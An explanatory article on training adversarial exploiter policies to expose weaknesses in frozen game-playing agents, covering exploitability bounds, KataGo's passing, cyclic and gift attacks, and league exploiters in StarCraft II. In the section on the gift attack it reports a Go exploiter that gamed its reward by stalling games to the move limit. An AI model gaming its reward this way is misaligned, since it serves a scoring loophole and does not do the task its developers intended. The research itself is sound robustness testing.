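# Training one exploiter or many to find the weaknesses of a game-playing agent

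## What does an exploiter measure?

Computer programs play chess, Go, poker and many video games at least as well as strong human players. Many recent ones learned by self-play, which means playing a very large number of games against copies of themselves and shifting toward whatever won. Such a program, or agent, follows a policy, which gives the probability of each possible move in every situation the agent can observe. An agent that beats familiar opponents may still lose to unfamiliar ones, and nobody can test it against every possible opponent. Researchers therefore train an exploiter, a second policy whose only purpose is to beat one particular agent. The agent under test is the target agent (many papers say "victim"), and it stays frozen, meaning it does not learn while the exploiter trains against it.

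Match results alone can hide how exploitable a player is. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who mixes the three moves equally only ties with a player who always throws rock, although anyone who notices the habit can beat the rock player every time. The same thing happens in poker. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) studied entrants to the annual computer poker competition, whose top three programs in 2016 finished within a few hundredths of a big blind per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Against an opponent built to punish them, the programs tested in the paper lost several big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

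### Freezing one player

While both players are learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Freezing the target agent fixes the probabilities with which it chooses each action in a given situation. The exploiter can then treat the target agent as part of the rules of the game, like a roll of the dice.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) treats a two-player game between simulated robots as a single-player problem by keeping the target agent's policy frozen. In the two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the exploiter's action a and the target agent's action a′. Since a′ always comes from the same frozen policy, it can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a transition rule that depends only on s and a. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem of reinforcement learning (learning by trial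 and error from a numerical reward), so any ordinary algorithm for such problems can train the exploiter. The exploiter does not need the target agent's weights or source code, only the chance to play against it many times.

The optimal policy in this single-player problem is the best response, the policy that scores highest against the target agent among all possible policies. It need not be good at the game in general. For example, a best response to a chess program with one blind spot may steer every game toward that blind spot and lose badly to opponents without it.

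### Exploitability and the lower bound

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Write u(e, t) for the expected score of exploiter e against target agent t, counting a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Write v for the value of the game, the score that e's side gets when both sides play perfectly. If b is the best response to t, then

exploitability of t = u(b, t) − v.

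Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against the target agent than against perfect play. When the players take each seat equally often, v is 0, so an agent with zero exploitability cannot lose on average to anyone.

Any exploiter at all, however badly trained, gives a lower bound on this number:

u(e, t) ≤ u(b, t), because b scores highest of all policies;

so u(e, t) − v ≤ exploitability of t.

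Suppose the target agent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An exploiter that always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Mixtures of the three fall in between, so always playing paper is the best response and the target's exploitability is 0.25. Testing only an exploiter that always plays rock would give a correct but uninformative lower bound of 0.

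The same quantity can be stated as a win rate. If a draw counts as half a win, "always paper" scores 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points above the 50% it would score against perfect play. The margin in win rate is always half the margin on the scale from −1 to +1.

Papers report exploitability on different scales. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) averages the best response's winnings over the two seats. One seat's value is the negative of the other's, so v cancels and the average can be computed without knowing it. Other papers report the sum over the two seats, called NashConv, which is twice as large. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the exploiter's raw success rate in the fighting game Street Fighter as the exploitability, so 50% on its scale corresponds to zero on the scale used here.

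The argument also needs two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, a best response to the others still exists, but there is no longer a single value that perfect play guarantees, so the exploiter's score has no natural zero point.

### How loose the bound can be

In small games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly by going through every position. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* presents ways to avoid much of that work and applies them to poker. Exact calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit form, which has about 10^160. Rudolph and colleagues have since released exact calculations for five games with millions of distinguishable situations, each taking under two minutes on ordinary hardware. In larger games,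 a trained or hand-built exploiter is usually the only option, and its score may be far below what the best response would achieve.

Lisý and Bowling show how an exploiter's winnings can depend on the bets it is allowed to make. Their example is a poker player that calls every bet regardless of its cards. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning exceeds one half, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Their own search method, which looks one action ahead, won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 big blinds per hand when it could make large bets in all four rounds, and 49 when it could make them only in the last two. Each figure is a correct lower bound on the same player's exploitability. Restricting large bets to the last two rounds raised the score because the method was greedy and would otherwise bet everything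 as soon as it was the favourite. The restriction forced it to wait.

Learned exploiters can come much closer. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters that combine a neural network with look-ahead search, and tested them on small versions of poker and liar's dice where the exact answer is available. The exploiters recovered between 86% and 97% of it. This is weak evidence about large games, where the search is harder and there is no exact answer to check against. In chess, the same method beat a target agent trained for 50,000 updates but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers attribute this failure to the exploiter having no signal to learn from if it never wins a game. A low score can therefore mean either that the target agent is robust or that the exploiter never started learning.

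In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) froze a saved version of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trained exploiters against it for a million steps each. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against its exploiter. That puts its exploitability at 6 percentage points or more, provided the two sides shared the seats evenly. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the bound holds for expected winnings and 1,000 hands is only a sample. A larger exploiter network scored no higher, which removes one possible reason for a loose bound but leaves others, such as poor exploration. The researchers say that an optimal exploiter might do better.

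Researchers currently accept this looseness and try to hold it constant. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compute exploitability exactly where they can. In two larger games, they train exploiters against each frozen agent for a fixed 3,000 gradient steps and report the result as a budgeted lower bound. They compare these bounds only between agents that faced the same search effort, and never compare them with exact values. This rule is sensible but does not fully remove the problem, because one agent's weaknesses may be harder to find even if that agent is no harder to beat.

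### Bounding the loss and listing the weaknesses

Besides the number discussed so far, an exploiter produces games that a developer can watch. An exploit is the line of play by which an exploiter wins, and a weakness is the fault in the target agent that the exploit uses. Several exploits may use the same weakness.

Timbers and colleagues explain why exploitability alone is not enough to judge an agent. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats each of them every time, but the first is a much better player. The researchers suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it wins. They mention that exploiters can also help developers find and repair weaknesses.

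For that second use, the worst case is only part of what matters. For example, an agent might play a fair game without draws, where the opponent chooses the opening, and lose 70% of games in one opening, 60% in another and 50% in all the rest. A best response always picks the first, so the exploitability is 70 − 50 = 20 points. If one exploiter has found the 70% opening and another then finds the 60% opening, the exploitability is still 20 points, because an opponent gains nothing by sometimes playing the 60% opening instead. Even a complete list of the agent's faults would give the same worst case as the first fault alone.

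The second exploiter still helps the developer a good deal, however. If she repairs the first opening and knows of no other, she may believe that the agent is now sound. From the second exploiter's games, she knows that 10 points of exploitability will remain after the repair, and where to look for them. If the exploiters had come in the opposite order, the second would have both raised the bound from 10 to 20 and added an entry to the list.

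The value of training many exploiters therefore depends largely on their purpose. Only the strongest exploiter matters for the bound, but a weak one may be useful for the list if it wins in a new way.

### Exploiters that win by falling over

Both uses appear in the paper that made learned exploiters widely known. Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against frozen target agents in four games in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a penalty shootout, a race to a finish line past a blocker, and sumo wrestling in a humanoid and a four-legged version. Another group had trained the target agents by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. The exploiters trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

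In the race, called You Shall Not Pass, the exploiter plays the blocker. It never stands up but crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The exploiter wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play. A blocker that moves at random or not at all wins less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the exploiter's success. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner won 99% of its games against the exploiter, but did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. The weakness therefore lies in how the runner reacts to what it sees, and it would have won by simply running to the line.

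The sumo results are less dramatic. A humanoid wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the exploiters learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. One target agent fell over trying to tackle the kneeling figure in 88% of games. Exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against two other targets, less than ordinary opponents did. For those two, the ordinary opponents' win rates give the better lower bound on exploitability, even though those opponents were not trained as exploiters. The exploiters did poorly throughout in the four-legged version.

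Changing the blocker gained 39 points, so the runner and its ordinary opponent were not both playing perfectly against each other. Gleave and colleagues draw this conclusion and describe their method as "constructively lower-bounding the exploitability" of the target agent. They also recommend it for uncovering unexpected failures. However, subtracting 50 from the 86% would not give the runner's exploitability, because the race is not symmetric and nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would beat a perfect runner.

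They trained five exploiters against each target agent, differing only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the chance events of training. The training curves show the median win rate of the five, with a band from the lowest to the highest, so readers can see how reliably the method works. The summary of results gives only the win rate of the best exploiter over 1,000 games, which is the right choice for a lower bound. Neither the curves nor the summary shows whether the five won in the same way.

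A follow-up experiment suggests that this omission matters. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further to resist the known exploit, and the exploiter's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained new exploiters against the retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the first had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The new exploiters also beat the original runner, so at least one more way of winning had apparently been available from the start, and the best of the five original exploiters had not used it.

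## Why do separate exploiters often find the same weakness?

The simplest way to train many exploiters is to repeat the same training with new random seeds. Researchers often do this to check that a result is reliable, so they want the runs to agree. Timbers and colleagues repeated their chess experiment for this reason, and three separate runs gave similar results. A developer who wants a list of weaknesses hopes the runs will differ, because five runs that end in the same exploit add only one weakness to the list.

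### How training settles on one exploit

An exploiter that starts from random play wins its first games by accident. Training then makes whatever it did in those games more likely. It is therefore more likely to learn an exploit that often occurs in random play than one that needs a long, exact sequence of moves, even if both would win equally often once learned. A new seed changes which accidental wins happen first, but the same exploits remain common in random play, so separate exploiters often learn the same one.

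A simplified model shows how this head start grows. Suppose that before each game the exploiter picks one of several fixed lines of play, and picks line i with probability π_i. Line i wins a fraction r_i of its games, and R is the exploiter's overall win rate. A basic policy-gradient method (PPO belongs to this family) keeps a score for each line, where a higher score means a higher probability, and changes the score for line i in proportion to

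π_i × (r_i − R).

Suppose lines A and B both win every game and all other lines lose. At first the exploiter plays A in 1% of its games and B in 0.01%. The score for A then rises a hundred times as fast as the score for B, only because the exploiter tries A a hundred times as often. Later, when it plays A in 99% of its games, R is about 0.99 and r_i − R is only about 0.01 for both lines. If the exploiter still tries B once in 10,000 games, the score for B now rises at a hundredth of its original speed, because an exploiter that already wins almost every game has almost nothing to gain from another way of winning.

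Training can also stop at an exploit that wins less often than another would. If A won only 80% of its games, the exploiter would gain by switching to B. But small changes to A might only make it worse, and B might be too different for the exploiter to find by chance. Researchers call an exploit like A a local optimum.

Exploiters are even more likely to find the same weakness when they share a starting point. Researchers often save computing time by starting a new exploiter as a copy of an earlier one. The copy already has a way of winning, and training mostly adapts it to the new target agent. Runs that start from the same copy therefore begin with the same strategy, even if their random seeds differ.

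Separate exploiters may also find the same weakness because the target agent has only one serious weakness, or one so broad that most exploiters run into it. The results would look the same if the agent had other serious weaknesses but the search kept stopping at this one.

### How many weaknesses repeated runs find

A short calculation shows how much extra runs can be expected to add. Suppose that one training run finds weakness j with probability p_j. The run misses it with probability 1 − p_j, so k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p_j)^k. The average number of distinct weaknesses that k runs find is therefore

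sum over all j of [1 − (1 − p_j)^k].

Suppose a target agent has three weaknesses, and each run finds one of them, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Ten runs are almost certain to find the first weakness, but have a 57% chance of finding the second and an 18% chance of finding the third. On average, they find about 1.75 of the three. If the probabilities were equal, they would find about 2.95 on average.

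| Number of runs | Weaknesses found, probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 | Weaknesses found, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.95 |
| 50 | 2.62 | 3.00 |

Fifty runs with the uneven probabilities find about as many weaknesses as five runs with equal ones. A developer would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the rarest weakness.

The same arithmetic shows that agreement between runs is weak evidence that no other weaknesses exist. In the uneven example, all ten runs find the most common weakness 35% of the time, and the developer then sees no sign of the other two. Even if all five exploiters that Gleave and colleagues trained against one target agent used the same weakness, up to 45% of further runs could still find something else, at the 95% confidence level. After ten agreeing runs, that upper limit is 26%.

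The model assumes that researchers can tell which weakness each run exploited, and that the runs are independent repeats of one method. The probabilities depend on both the method and the target agent. Changing the starting point or the reward changes these probabilities, which can help more than adding runs.

Training settings that suit one target agent may also be wrong for another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defended agents against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. These attackers distort what the agent observes instead of playing against it. The strongest 5% of attackers against one agent hardly overlapped with the strongest 5% against another. This comparison covers only the attackers' strength, so it doesn't show whether they used different weaknesses. It suggests, though, that a few runs with settings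 chosen for another agent can miss what a wider search would find.

### Go programs that passed too early

These effects are documented in unusual detail for Go, because researchers kept attacking the same program after each repair. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

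Most strong Go programs follow the design of AlphaZero, a self-play program from DeepMind. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style agent, whose network, without any search, won every game against two established Go programs. Their exploiter still learned to beat the agent at every search level they tried, although learning took longer when the agent searched more. The exploiter kept playing until the board was nearly full. Then both sides passed, and the exploiter won on the count.

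This exploit depends on how computers score Go. Human players would agree to remove the exploiter's dead stones, which could not escape capture, and the agent would have won, but most computer Go software counts every stone still on the board. The agent's network predicted a win until the end. It also rated passing as so unlikely that the search barely explored it until late in the game. In one position, further search lowered the estimated value of passing from a certain win to 0.23, but the search had already visited that move so many times that the agent passed anyway. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had encountered such boards only at the very start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they lose.

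Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their exploiters learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but from games against a frozen KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies during search. Their learning rule differs from the one in the simplified model but creates a similar feedback loop. The exploiter's network suggests moves, the search mostly explores those moves, and the network then learns to imitate the search.

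Wang and colleagues first trained the exploiter against an early saved version of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They used this sequence of opponents, which they call a curriculum, to avoid the run of losses that may have stalled training in chess.

The first exploiter also won through passing. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the exploiter passed too, and KataGo scored nothing for the area because it still contained enemy stones. The exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip), about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

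Two research groups attacking two different agents thus found much the same fault, so it was evidently easy to find. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple strategies they wrote by hand, and one of these, playing white, won almost half its games against the unprotected KataGo.

### Rings of stones

Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. The passing exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games against this version, which otherwise played about as well as before. When the researchers trained a new exploiter against it, that exploiter found a very different weakness.

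The exploiter lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence. The exploiter won all 1,048 test games against the protected KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo plays far better than any human. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the exploit from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

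The cyclic exploiter also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though this version could pass freely. The cyclic weakness was therefore already present when training the first exploiter turned up an easier one. That first exploiter, which relied on passing, was effective mainly against KataGo without search. Its win rate fell to 15% against KataGo with 8 visits, unless it used a simulation of KataGo's moves that took much more computation. Someone who knew only about the passing weakness might have concluded that a little search made KataGo safe.

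Finding and developing the cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 109 times as much compute as the passing attack. Some of that compute went to games against a KataGo that was searching heavily, so the ratio overstates how much harder the cyclic attack was to discover. Blocking the passing attack was the most important change between the two runs, but the second run also began its curriculum with an earlier version of KataGo.

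KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original exploiter's win rate dropped steadily, and it lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the same exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the cyclic attack. Because it had started as a cyclic exploiter, its continued use of that attack is weak evidence about whether KataGo had other weaknesses to find.

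### Starting from an earlier exploiter

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this starting point. They started some runs from an early copy of the cyclic exploiter, saved after 164 GPU-days of training, when it could already beat KataGo without search but did not yet use the cyclic attack. This kept the benefit of earlier training while leaving the exploiter freer to find another way to win.

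In one run from the early copy, the exploiter found what the researchers call the gift attack against a December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. The exploiter won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, and the researchers consider KataGo superhuman at 64. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

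In the same run, the exploiter found another easy way to earn reward: it prolonged games until the move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board as it stood. Stalling could have earned it reward in positions that it would have lost if play had continued. When 59% of games were ending this way, Tseng and colleagues began counting them as losses, which reduced the share to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than the one for an ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped. The gift attack therefore came from a run with an unusual starting point and a reward that the researchers changed during training.

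A second exploiter played against the same December 2023 network but started from the fine-tuned cyclic exploiter of Wang and colleagues. It kept using the cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The contrast fits the idea that exploiters inherit their strategies from the network they start from, although the two runs also used different curricula.

Even among cyclic exploiters, chance seems to decide how good a version of the attack a training run finds. The exploiter that won 65% of its games made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this exploiter and the gift exploiter to the program's training. By May 2024, the gift exploiter's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% and the cyclic exploiter's from 65% to 3%, at the same search levels. Tseng and colleagues then trained another exploiter against the May 2024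 network, from the same cyclic starting point. It built larger rings and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

This new exploiter also won more often against the December 2023 network than the one trained specifically for that network, with 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. It had received 293 GPU-days of further training, while the earlier exploiter had received 1,098. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier run had found a narrow form of the cyclic attack that small changes could not improve, and that its long curriculum had slowed it down.

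### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo could learn to withstand a long series of attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic exploiter. In each round they first hardened KataGo by training it further so that known exploits would stop working. It played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. They then froze the hardened version and trained the exploiter further until it could beat that version or had used up its allotted compute. After nine rounds they had nine hardened versions, numbered 1 to 9, and an exploiter trained against each. Training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days in total, while hardening KataGo took only 282.

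They tested every exploiter against every version and arranged the win rates in payoff matrices, one for each search level, with a row for each version and a column for each exploiter. Each exploiter usually beat the version it trained on, as the diagonal shows, especially when KataGo used 16 visits or fewer. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds. Newer exploiters did well against older versions, even though their training data no longer included any games from earlier rounds. Many of the new exploits would therefore have worked on KataGo before the hardening that prompted them.

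Exploiters 5, 6 and 8 broke the pattern on the diagonal, doing poorly against their own versions once KataGo used 16 visits or more. Each of these versions looks fairly robust if judged only by its own exploiter, but exploiter 9 beat all three, even when they used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that versions 5, 6 and 8 were no more robust than version 9, and that their exploiters had become stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that worked a little.

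They describe this as a guess, and the evidence supports only part of it. Exploiter 9's wins prove that the three versions could be beaten, but ways of beating them may still have been harder to find than for other versions. The failed exploiters also had less preparation. In training, exploiter 5 met opponents with at most 32 visits, and exploiters 6 and 8 met opponents with at most 16. Exploiter 9 trained against up to 512 visits and used 1,005 GPU-days, compared with about 300 each for exploiters 6 and 8. Whatever the cause, training only one exploiter per version would have given the wrong impression of all three.

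Version 9 usually beat exploiters 1 to 8, but exploiter 9 won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. All nine exploiters used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences were enough to defeat a KataGo that had learned to stop the previous form. A human who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop them all, so the attacks could count as one weakness or nine, depending on the definition.

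Each of the nine exploiters had started from the one before, so they may have shared a weakness to attack because each inherited it from the last. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another exploiter against version 9, starting from the early copy that had led to the gift attack. It still learned a cyclic attack. This exploiter leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on its next move, while KataGo builds a long ring with small gaps in it. The exploiter then threatens to cut through one of the gaps. KataGo closes the gap when it should be capturing stones, and loses the whole ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, KataGo's developer agrees that this is still a cyclic attack.

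The atari exploiter won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers had expected the fully trained cyclic exploiter to be a better starting point, and they used it for another run against version 9. That run also produced a cyclic attack that worked at 512 visits and failed at 4,096.

The table lists the main exploiters Tseng and colleagues trained. The last row concerns a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from the one KataGo used.

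| Starting point of the exploiter | Target agent | Exploit found | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy, not yet cyclic | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits |
| Fine-tuned cyclic exploiter | KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Fine-tuned cyclic exploiter | KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Exploiter 8 | Version 9 | Cyclic | 59% at 4,096 visits |
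| Early copy, not yet cyclic | Version 9 | Cyclic | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Original cyclic exploiter | Version 9 | Cyclic | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |
| Original cyclic exploiter | Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every run that started from a cyclic exploiter also ended with a cyclic exploiter. The two runs that started from the early copy produced different results, but they faced different target agents, and two runs are too few to estimate any probability. KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift attack. Version 9 descends from a 2022 network, so it may well have had this fault too, even though the atari exploiter didn't find it.

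The early copy was not a neutral starting point either. It came from the run that later discovered the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues see similarities between its play and the atari exploiter's. Being good at Go apparently did little to help an exploiter find a way to beat KataGo. When the team started one from KataGo's own network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had made clear progress.

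Part of the explanation probably lies in the Go programs themselves. The original cyclic exploiter, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These rates are low, but a player weak enough to lose to human amateurs would normally be expected to win no games at all. The transformer result rules out the convolutional networks that these programs share as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring of stones, because its opponent has the same weakness.

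### KataGo since 2024

In May 2024 KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, because they would have had to adapt their software. Training has continued, and in spring 2026 KataGo's project site listed a network from 22 March 2026 as the strongest. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not show how a network would fare against an exploiter.

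In the summer of 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search. The new design may not fix the problem, since a vision transformer has already lost to the cyclic attack. But that program was much weaker, with 563 GPU-days of training compared with more than 41,000 for KataGo's May 2024 network, so the new networks might do better. Nobody appears to have published an exploiter attack on KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the cyclic and gift attacks still work.

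## How can exploiters be trained to find different weaknesses?

To find more weaknesses, a developer has to change something between training runs. The change can be as small as a new random seed or as large as a reward for playing unlike every earlier exploiter. Larger changes make exploiters less likely to repeat the same exploit, but they usually take more resources, and some produce exploiters that are different but not useful.

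### New seeds and new starting points

Changing only the random seed is the weakest way to make exploiters differ. It requires no new code and no decision about what should count as different, and any number of runs can happen in parallel. But each exploiter needs a full training run, and most of them may find the same exploit.

Song, Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem in simulated football (*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, 2023). They trained teams against the simulator's built-in team, which follows fixed rules and so acts as a frozen target agent. Across a range of training settings, mostly with four seeds each, they report that all the trained teams settled on one style of play. The players push up into the other half, where they catch opponents offside, and then charge at the goal. The built-in team sometimes fails to recognise that its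 players are offside, and it defends badly against the charge.

Starting an exploiter's training from a different point is a stronger change. In Go, training from an early copy of one exploiter led to the gift attack, while training from later copies kept producing cyclic attacks. The early copy was a by-product of another experiment, but researchers can also create starting points on purpose.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) varied how exploiters play StarCraft II, a video game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and fights in real time. They first trained a network to imitate human players from about 310,000 recorded games. They then made six copies and trained each one further on games that featured a particular unit or tactic, such as the flying Mutalisk or an early rush with worker units. In test games, the six copies built visibly different armies.

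This needs a large collection of human games. Without one, a researcher can train the starting points against different opponents. Song and colleagues found it very hard to teach a football team to pass by rewarding passes, because most of the extra passes were pointless and many lost the ball. When they trained a team against opponents who pressed hard for the ball, it learned to pass well with rewards only for goals scored and conceded.

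Choosing starting points also builds the researchers' assumptions into the search. Six common human tactics are a sensible list for StarCraft, but researchers would not have thought to list a blocker that lies down or a ring of Go stones. Training can also erase the differences between exploiters. Han and colleagues counter this by penalizing each exploiter for straying from its starting policy. This keeps the exploiters different, but it also makes it harder for them to abandon a tactic that is not working.

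### Different roles and rewards

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, used exploiters that trained against different opponents. It trained in a league, a growing collection of agents and their saved copies. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of exploiter in this league. A main exploiter plays only against the latest version of a main agent, one of the agents DeepMind wanted to make strong, so it learns whatever beats that version. A league exploiter plays against the whole history of the league, which favours exploits that work on many of its members.

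AlphaStar's main agent kept learning throughout training, while its exploiters were periodically reset. After a set amount of training, or once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games, DeepMind returned it to the network that had learned from human games. A reset discards the current exploit and gives the next run a chance to find another. From the published figures, Han and colleagues estimate that main exploiters reset about once a day and league exploiters about every two days on average. After each reset, an exploiter has to relearn how to beat a main agent that never resets. Han and colleagues interpret AlphaStar's payoff matrix as showing that the main exploiters rarely caught up as training went on, although the league exploiters kept improving.

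This problem becomes severe with less computing power. The TStarBot-X league processed game data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's arrangement of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several repetitions, the main agent converged on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of unit. Giving each exploiter as much training between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days each time. With less training, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as it improved.

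Han and colleagues therefore changed what an exploiter resets to. A specific exploiter returns to one of the six specialised copies. An evolutionary exploiter continues from the predecessor with the best win rate against the main agent. It becomes strong but tends to refine a single strategy. When the periods between resets were too short, the league filled up with strong exploiters that all played alike.

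The adaptive evolutionary exploiter is a compromise between continuing from a predecessor and starting afresh. It considers only predecessors that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the current main agent, and continues from the one closest to 50%. If none qualifies, it returns to its original starting point. For example, if the latest exploiter wins 60% of its games and no other predecessor qualifies, the next one starts afresh and may find a different weakness. If the main agent later learns to hold that exploiter to 48%, a new exploiter can continue from it and improve it.

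The main TStarBot-X run lasted 57 days and had one main agent and eight adaptive evolutionary exploiters. Six of the exploiters began from the specialised copies and two from the general one. Together, the exploiters used two-thirds of the training GPUs. Han and colleagues then played half of the saved agents against one another in about four million games. They found that the exploiters had stayed competitive with the main agent throughout the run, unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters.

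Part of this result follows from the reset rule, which keeps training exploiters that are nearly level with the main agent. In week-long trials on the same hardware, exploiters in the new league used a much wider range of units than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league. But many of the new league's exploiters started with specialised tactics and faced a penalty for leaving them, so some of the variety was there from the beginning. Exploiters with different armies may also be exploiting the same weakness. For example, a main agent that scouts too late could lose to both Mutalisks and a worker rush.

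ROA-Star, a StarCraft II system from 2023, used goal-conditioned exploiters, which receive a goal, such as a strategy to follow, as an extra input. This lets one network learn to attack in several ways. Its developers reported that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which had no goals of this kind. The search still depends on which goals the researchers supply.

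Exploiters can also be given different rewards to direct them towards different weaknesses. Song and colleagues suggest training one football exploiter with rewards for attacking, such as shots and moving the ball forward, and another with rewards for defending by marking opponents closely and winning the ball. The attacking exploiter should test the main agent's defence, and the defending exploiter its attack. This design is reasonable, but Song and colleagues do not compare the two exploiters or show that they found different weaknesses. Late in their league training, each new exploiter took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate, so every extra role adds considerable training time.

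Bairamian and colleagues also change the reward, but to speed up training. An exploiter that receives a reward only at the end of a game learns slowly. Their Minimax Exploiter also receives a small penalty after each move, based on the target agent's estimate of how good its own position is. An outside tester may not have access to these estimates. In Connect 4, the Minimax Exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary exploiter, even though the target agent looked only three moves ahead and so its estimates were poor for most positions.

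They measured speed, not variety, but the Minimax reward probably also affects which weaknesses an exploiter finds. During a cyclic attack, KataGo's network usually predicts that KataGo will win until shortly before it loses its stones. An exploiter trained with the Minimax reward would therefore receive penalties for most of the game. The reward would steer it toward positions that the network correctly rates as bad for KataGo, and away from positions that the network misjudges.

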